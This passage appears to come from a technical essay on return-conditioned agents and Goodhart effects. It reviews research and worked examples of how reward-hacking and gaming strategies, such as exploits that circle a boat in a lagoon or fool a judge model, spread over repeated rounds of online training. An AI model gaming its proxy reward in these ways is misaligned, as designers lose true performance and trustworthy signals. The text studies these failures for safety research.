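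The same inequality applies to whole trajectories if ρ is the correlation between U and V in D. An idealised policy that selects a share α of D has χ² = 1/α − 1. The next table gives the lowest correlation that guarantees an improvement over plain imitation when U is standard normal, whatever the distribution of V.

| Trajectories selected | Average gain in proxy return | χ² | Correlation needed |
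|---|---|---|---|
| Top half | 0.80 | 1 | 0.60 |
| Top tenth | 1.75 | 9 | 0.81 |
| Top hundredth | 2.67 | 99 | 0.96 |
| Moderate band of a tenth, centred near 1 | 0.99 | 9 | 0.94 |

The moderate band needs a much higher correlation than the top tenth because it departs as far from D for a smaller gain in score. Correlation is therefore better evidence for a mild quantilizer than for a moderate target. Because correlation is a single number for the whole distribution, it can't show where the true-return curve peaks.

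A small sample can also overstate the correlation. In the example with rare large errors, the true correlation is about 0.63, but a sample of 20 trajectories has a 36 percent chance of containing no large errors, in which case the estimate would be about 0.89.

Laidlaw and colleagues turned their bound into a training method that maximises the proxy minus a penalty for departing from the base policy. In the glucose simulation, the true reward was −72,600 for the base policy and −599,000 after unrestricted training on the proxy. With the best penalty it was −47,600, close to the −43,400 from training on the true reward. The improvement in the pandemic simulation was much smaller. The penalty had to compare the situations the policies reached, since penalising differences in their choice of actions brought no real improvement in either simulation. But the researchers used the true reward to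 choose the strength of each penalty, which a designer with only a proxy can't do.

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, train a policy for the worst true reward that has a given correlation with the proxy. This gives a sharper guarantee:

ρG − √(1 − ρ²) × √(χ² − G²)

At ρ = 0.9, it raises the guaranteed gain for the top tenth from 0.50 to 0.52. However, both formulas become positive at the same correlation, so the table above doesn't change. In the experiments, the new method usually had better worst-case results than Laidlaw and colleagues' method.

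Liu and colleagues also point out that the correlation gives no information about situations the base policy never visits, where the true reward could be arbitrarily bad. An idealised return-conditioned policy stays within the records, but a trained network may not. Liu and colleagues know of no principled way to choose ρ. In their experiments, they tried several values and kept the one whose policy had the best worst-case return. The chosen ρ ranged from 0.3 for traffic to 0.9 for glucose, but these values don't measure how accurate each proxy is.

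### Limiting capability instead of the score

An imperfect proxy can still be useful to an agent that doesn't optimise it very hard. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) prove a version of this in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*. They first show that, under certain conditions, a highly capable agent that maximises a fixed proxy for outcomes will cause a catastrophe unless the proxy contains an enormous amount of information about what the designer wants. They define a catastrophe as a result much worse than an agent would achieve if it knew nothing about its environment or the designer's goal.

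Their second result, which they call Goldilocks' Law, concerns an agent with limited capability. The agent starts from a distribution P₀ over the best policies available without such knowledge. It then chooses a new distribution P to maximise

λ × (average proxy reward) − KL(P, P₀)

where λ is the optimisation pressure. However little information the designer can supply, there is some proxy within that limit and some positive λ for which the agent does better than any uninformed policy. The only condition is that some of the starting policies may turn out better than others.

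When λ is close to zero, the average true reward changes with λ at a rate equal to the covariance of the proxy and the true reward under P₀, so even a weakly informative proxy helps at first. Neither this argument nor the theorem shows how far λ can rise before the benefit disappears. The theorem guarantees only that a suitable proxy exists, which may not be the one the designer has. Marklund and colleagues note that, in practice, stopping training early and keeping a policy close to a base model limit both the system's capability and how much value it can produce.

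Even a target score only slightly above the average discards every record with a different score, whereas pressure close to zero barely changes the starting distribution. In the earlier comparison with normally distributed scores, a policy with an exact target of 1 never used exploits that score above 3, while one that only averaged 1 sometimes did. If the exploits score between 0.9 and 1.1 instead, the policy with the exact target always finishes in that range, while the one that averages 1 does so only 8 percent of the time.

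## Does the protection last when the agent trains on its own behaviour?

The comparisons so far assume that D stays fixed. A policy that imitates fixed records can't do much better than the best of them, so designers may let it act, record the results and train it on those too. The records then contain more and more of the agent's own behaviour, and after a few rounds a target that was typical of honest human work may select quite different behaviour.

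### How online training changes the records

*Online Decision Transformer* (Zheng, Zhang and Grover, 2022) extended the Decision Transformer to train on its own behaviour. After ordinary training on recorded data, a buffer is filled with the highest-scoring recorded trajectories (1,000 in the paper's tests on simulated walking and running robots). The agent then plays a whole episode with a chosen target return, and the new trajectory replaces the oldest one in the buffer. Before training on it, the program replaces the target with the return the agent earned. An episode with a target of 100 that earned 60 therefore becomes an example of how to earn 60. Without this relabelling, learning soon levelled off at a poor result.

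After 1,000 new episodes, the buffer holds none of the original records. A designer who wanted a moderate target would have to fill the buffer differently at the start, since the top-scoring records may include few moderate returns.

Zheng and colleagues set the target at twice an expert's return. Targets that followed a percentile of the returns in the buffer did worse, and lower percentiles did worse than higher ones. Because the rewards were accurate, these results show how much cautious targets reduce performance, but not what Goodhart effects they might prevent.

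Online training also weakened the effect of the target. Before online training, the hopping robot's return rose with the target up to about 0.85 on the paper's scale. Afterwards, it levelled off at a target of about 0.1. Zheng and colleagues suggest that the model may have concentrated on a single policy. After online training at a high target, setting a lower one may therefore no longer restore the earlier behaviour.

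Some newer methods give the target even less influence. *Online Finetuning Decision Transformers with Pure RL Gradients* (Luo and Zhu, 2026) starts several attempts from the same state and reinforces those that earn more than the group's average. The network still receives a target, but the target doesn't affect which attempts are reinforced, so an agent with a target of 80 would learn to earn as much as it could. *Value-Guided Decision Transformer* (Zheng, Shen and colleagues) runs several targets in parallel and takes the proposed action with the highest estimated value. Both methods do well on standard benchmarks, but neither would keep an agent at a moderate return.

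### Three ways to set the target

*Safety considerations for online generative modeling* (Marks, 2022) discusses three versions of online training. The first keeps the same target return as the agent changes, which Marks likens to satisficing. The second uses a percentile target, which rises as returns improve. Marks likens this to quantilizing and is most excited about it. The third weights trajectories in proportion to exp(reward), so a trajectory with a very high reward becomes likely even if it is rare in the data. Marks considers this version much closer to an optimizer and is more nervous about it. He shows in an appendix that it is equivalent to maximising reward with a KL penalty.

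Marks wants agents that can eventually outperform their human demonstrators, which a fixed target largely prevents. The percentile version lets agents improve, but they pursue extreme rewards less aggressively than they would under exponential weighting.

His main safety argument is that new behaviour should spread slowly. Suppose the agent remembers 10,000 episodes, aims for the top 5 percent, and finds by chance an exploit that scores far above everything else. That episode is only one of the 500 in the top group. A policy that always used the exploit would predict the other 499 badly, so training should make the exploit only slightly more likely, and people would have time to step in.

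A commenter disagreed, arguing that if returns had followed a bell curve around 100 and one episode suddenly earned 10,000, the model should revise its estimate of the 95th percentile and switch to the exploit at once. Marks replied that the program calculates the percentile from the stored episodes instead of relying on the model's estimate, so one outlier among 10,000 episodes barely moves it. Marks is right about the algorithm that Zheng and colleagues describe.

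An exploit that spreads slowly at first may still take over quickly. Suppose the agent replaces all 10,000 episodes before each new round of training, and the exploit always lands in the top 5 percent. Its share then grows twentyfold each round, so the next three batches contain about 20, 400 and 8,000 exploits. A designer who reads the highest-scoring episodes in the first batch would easily find the exploit, so Marks's argument holds if somebody reads them. With a fixed target near 100, the exploit would never enter the group that the agent imitates.

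Marks calls his reasons argument sketches and adds several caveats. The method suits only tasks where people can demonstrate a safe baseline. An agent that trains online for long enough could come to treat deception or reward hacking as normal. Bad behaviour may also differ so little from good behaviour that it appears suddenly. Finally, imitation does not stop a network from developing hidden goals.

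He therefore proposed experiments, in which he would compare these agents with ones that maximise reward under a KL penalty:

- In small gridworlds, people would demonstrate the intended behaviour, such as watering tomatoes, when the agent could earn the same reward by putting a bucket on its head. Researchers would record when the trick appears and whether it spreads abruptly or in fits and starts.
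- A model would learn to summarise text with a reward model that never changes. Ordinary training in this setting had produced summaries that people disliked.
- An agent would play the Atari game Q*bert, which has a known exploit for unlimited points, to see how long it takes to find it.

Nobody seems to have published these comparisons for return-conditioned agents. Testing fixed moderate targets would require only one more setting in each experiment.

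### How selection accumulates

Suppose for now that a trajectory's score is fully determined, that the agent imitates perfectly and invents nothing new, and that each round's output replaces the old data. Conditioning on U = r leaves only trajectories that score r. The agent reproduces them and they score r again, so a second round removes none. Selecting the top half, by contrast, filters again each round, because each new distribution has its own top half.

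| Rule in each round | What remains after n rounds | Limit on expected hidden cost |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly r, which a share α of D scores | All trajectories with U = r | k/α |
| Top half | Top 1/2ⁿ of D | k × 2ⁿ |
| Top 5 percent | Top 1/20ⁿ of D | k × 20ⁿ |
| Weight by exp(λU) | D weighted by exp(nλU) | None if U has no upper limit |

In the boat race, 1 percent of the recorded boats circle in the lagoon. Keeping the top half in each round doubles that share, so it reaches 64 percent after six rounds. By the seventh round, every boat circles, and the expected hidden cost has risen from 1.2 to 120. With a target of 100, the share of circling boats and the guarantee stay the same after the first round.

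Marks's percentile rule could behave like either of these. If the agent aims for anything in the top 5 percent, selection accumulates from round to round. If it aims for exactly the 95th percentile and always hits it, every new episode has the same score, so the percentile stops moving. But real agents miss their targets. If their returns scatter around the target with a standard deviation of 5 points, and they can keep hitting near it as it rises, the 95th percentile rises by about 8 points a round. Three rounds then raise the target from 100 to about 125, although no boat on the course can reach even 120.

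### When a strategy only sometimes hits the target

A fixed target is stable only if a strategy fully determines its score. Often a strategy determines only the probability of scoring the target r. Training on the runs that scored r then favours strategies that do so more often, and each further round of training favours them again.

Suppose honest work scores r in 20 percent of runs and a gaming strategy does so in 90 percent. After n rounds, the odds of gaming are

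(starting odds) × (0.9 / 0.2)ⁿ

If gaming starts at 1 percent of the agent's behaviour, it rises to 4 percent after one round, then to 17, 48 and 81 percent over the next three. This assumes that the agent keeps one strategy for a whole run, copies it exactly and learns only from the latest runs that scored r. It also assumes constant success rates, although honest workers might improve with practice.

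*On the Convergence and Stability of Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning* (Štrupl, Szehr and colleagues, 2025) derives the general rule for a family of methods that includes the Online Decision Transformer. If an agent learns only from runs that hit the target it was given, each round multiplies the probability of an action by that action's chance of hitting the target. In the limit, the agent maximises the probability of hitting the target.

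The commenter who questioned slow spread had a similar worry, that an exploit might give an agent enough control over its score to finish on exactly the requested number, whereas normal work might end too high or too low. Marks answered that the agent copies past episodes with the requested return and doesn't try to maximise its chance of getting it. That is accurate for one round of training, but over many rounds, copying the successes produces much the same result as maximising that chance.

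How fast gaming grows relative to honest work depends only on the ratio of their success rates. If honest work hits the target return r 95 percent of the time and gaming hits it 99 percent of the time, gaming needs more than 100 rounds to grow from 1 percent of the agent's behaviour to half. If gaming hits r only 5 percent of the time, its share falls roughly 19-fold each round, and repeated training makes the agent safer. A program that copies the expected answers to a chosen number of tests can hit a moderate score very reliably, but an agent that happens to find an exploit late in an episode can't.

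This growth is also harder to notice than in Marks's example, because the gaming runs have the same score as the honest ones. When 4 percent of runs game the reward, a designer has to check about 68 runs at random to have a 95 percent chance of finding one that does.

#### Keeping some of the original records

Marks suggested that a fixed share of the training data, such as half, should always come from people. The next table applies this to the same example. In round 1, the agent trains only on the original records.

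| Training data after round 1 | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the agent's latest runs | 4% | 17% | 48% | 81% | 100% |
| Half of all runs are original | 4% | 11% | 22% | 37% | 72% |
| Half of the runs that scored r are original | 4% | 11% | 20% | 28% | 39% |
| Four-fifths of the runs that scored r are original | 4% | 7% | 8% | 9% | 10% |

If the designer keeps half of all runs, the agent's half of the data still eventually supplies more than three-quarters of the runs from which it learns to score r, because gaming runs score r more often. The designer should therefore hold the share constant among runs that reached the target. Even then, half isn't enough to keep gaming rare when gaming succeeds 4.5 times as often as honest work.

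### Evidence from repeated training

Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, studied how reinforcement learning spreads behaviour that the reward doesn't mention. They describe it with the Price equation from evolutionary biology. For a trait that belongs to the output itself, such as whether an answer is gaming, it gives

change in the trait's average level = Cov(w, s)

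where s measures the trait in an output and w is the factor by which training changes that output's probability. With a fixed target and fully determined scores, w is 1 for every remaining trajectory after the first round, so the covariance is zero and nothing changes. In the reliability example, w in the first round is 4.35 for gaming and 0.97 for honest work, and the share of gaming rises by about 3.3 percentage points.

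In one of their experiments, a small language model answered arithmetic questions with four options. Each question came with a hint saying that another person had suggested one of the options, and the reward depended only on whether the answer was correct. When hints were right at least half the time in training, the model ended up following almost every wrong hint in a separate test. When they were right 10 or 25 percent of the time, wrong hints ended up having almost no effect. A hint that is right 25 percent of the time is no better than a random guess, so following it earned nothing extra. The model maximised its reward and had no target score, but the experiment shows that a model can come to rely on a shortcut almost completely within 100 updates if the shortcut succeeds often enough.

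An earlier study included with *SpecBench* counted failures in agents that repeatedly revise code to improve a measured score. The score improved but performance on the real task didn't in 73.8 percent of attempts to speed up programs for graphics chips and 46.8 percent of attempts at a set of algorithm problems. Because the agents changed their code rather than themselves, these figures are evidence that repeated selection on a proxy often fails, but not that gaming grows from one generation of a model to the next.

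*Towards Agentic Self-Learning LLMs in Search Environment* (2025) describes a language model that learns from new questions generated each round, while a second model grades its answers. When the grader stayed fixed, the system began reward hacking. Retraining the grader on the new material substantially reduced this, and adding a small amount of real data near the end helped further.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, found a similar benefit from retraining the proxy. In each of four rounds, they collected preferences on the latest model's answers, trained a new reward model and optimised against it. A gold reward model again stood in for human judges. The gap between proxy and true reward tended to shrink over the rounds, but some of it remained under every design they tried. Keeping the preferences from all earlier rounds worked far better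 than using only the latest. Restarting each round from the original model was also robust, whereas models that continued from the previous round often failed to recover from early overoptimisation. For a return-conditioned policy, a restart would mean rescoring the original records with the improved proxy.

The return target should also change when the proxy does. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes training a large open model on conversations, with another model as judge. In the first version, scores on a separate evaluation peaked early and then collapsed as the model exploited its judge. Reflection then used stronger judges and better comparison answers, and corrected the flaws the model had exploited. In the final version, scores rose throughout training.

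Reflection also collected new human ratings of the latest model's answers every two weeks. Early on, raters cared most about whether an answer covered everything relevant, but as the model improved, they cared more about whether it stayed focused. A proxy that rewards coverage would therefore have become less accurate during training even if nobody gamed it. Moderate coverage scores might have gone to weak answers at first and to the best ones later, so a designer who trains online has to re-estimate the true-return curve as the agent changes.
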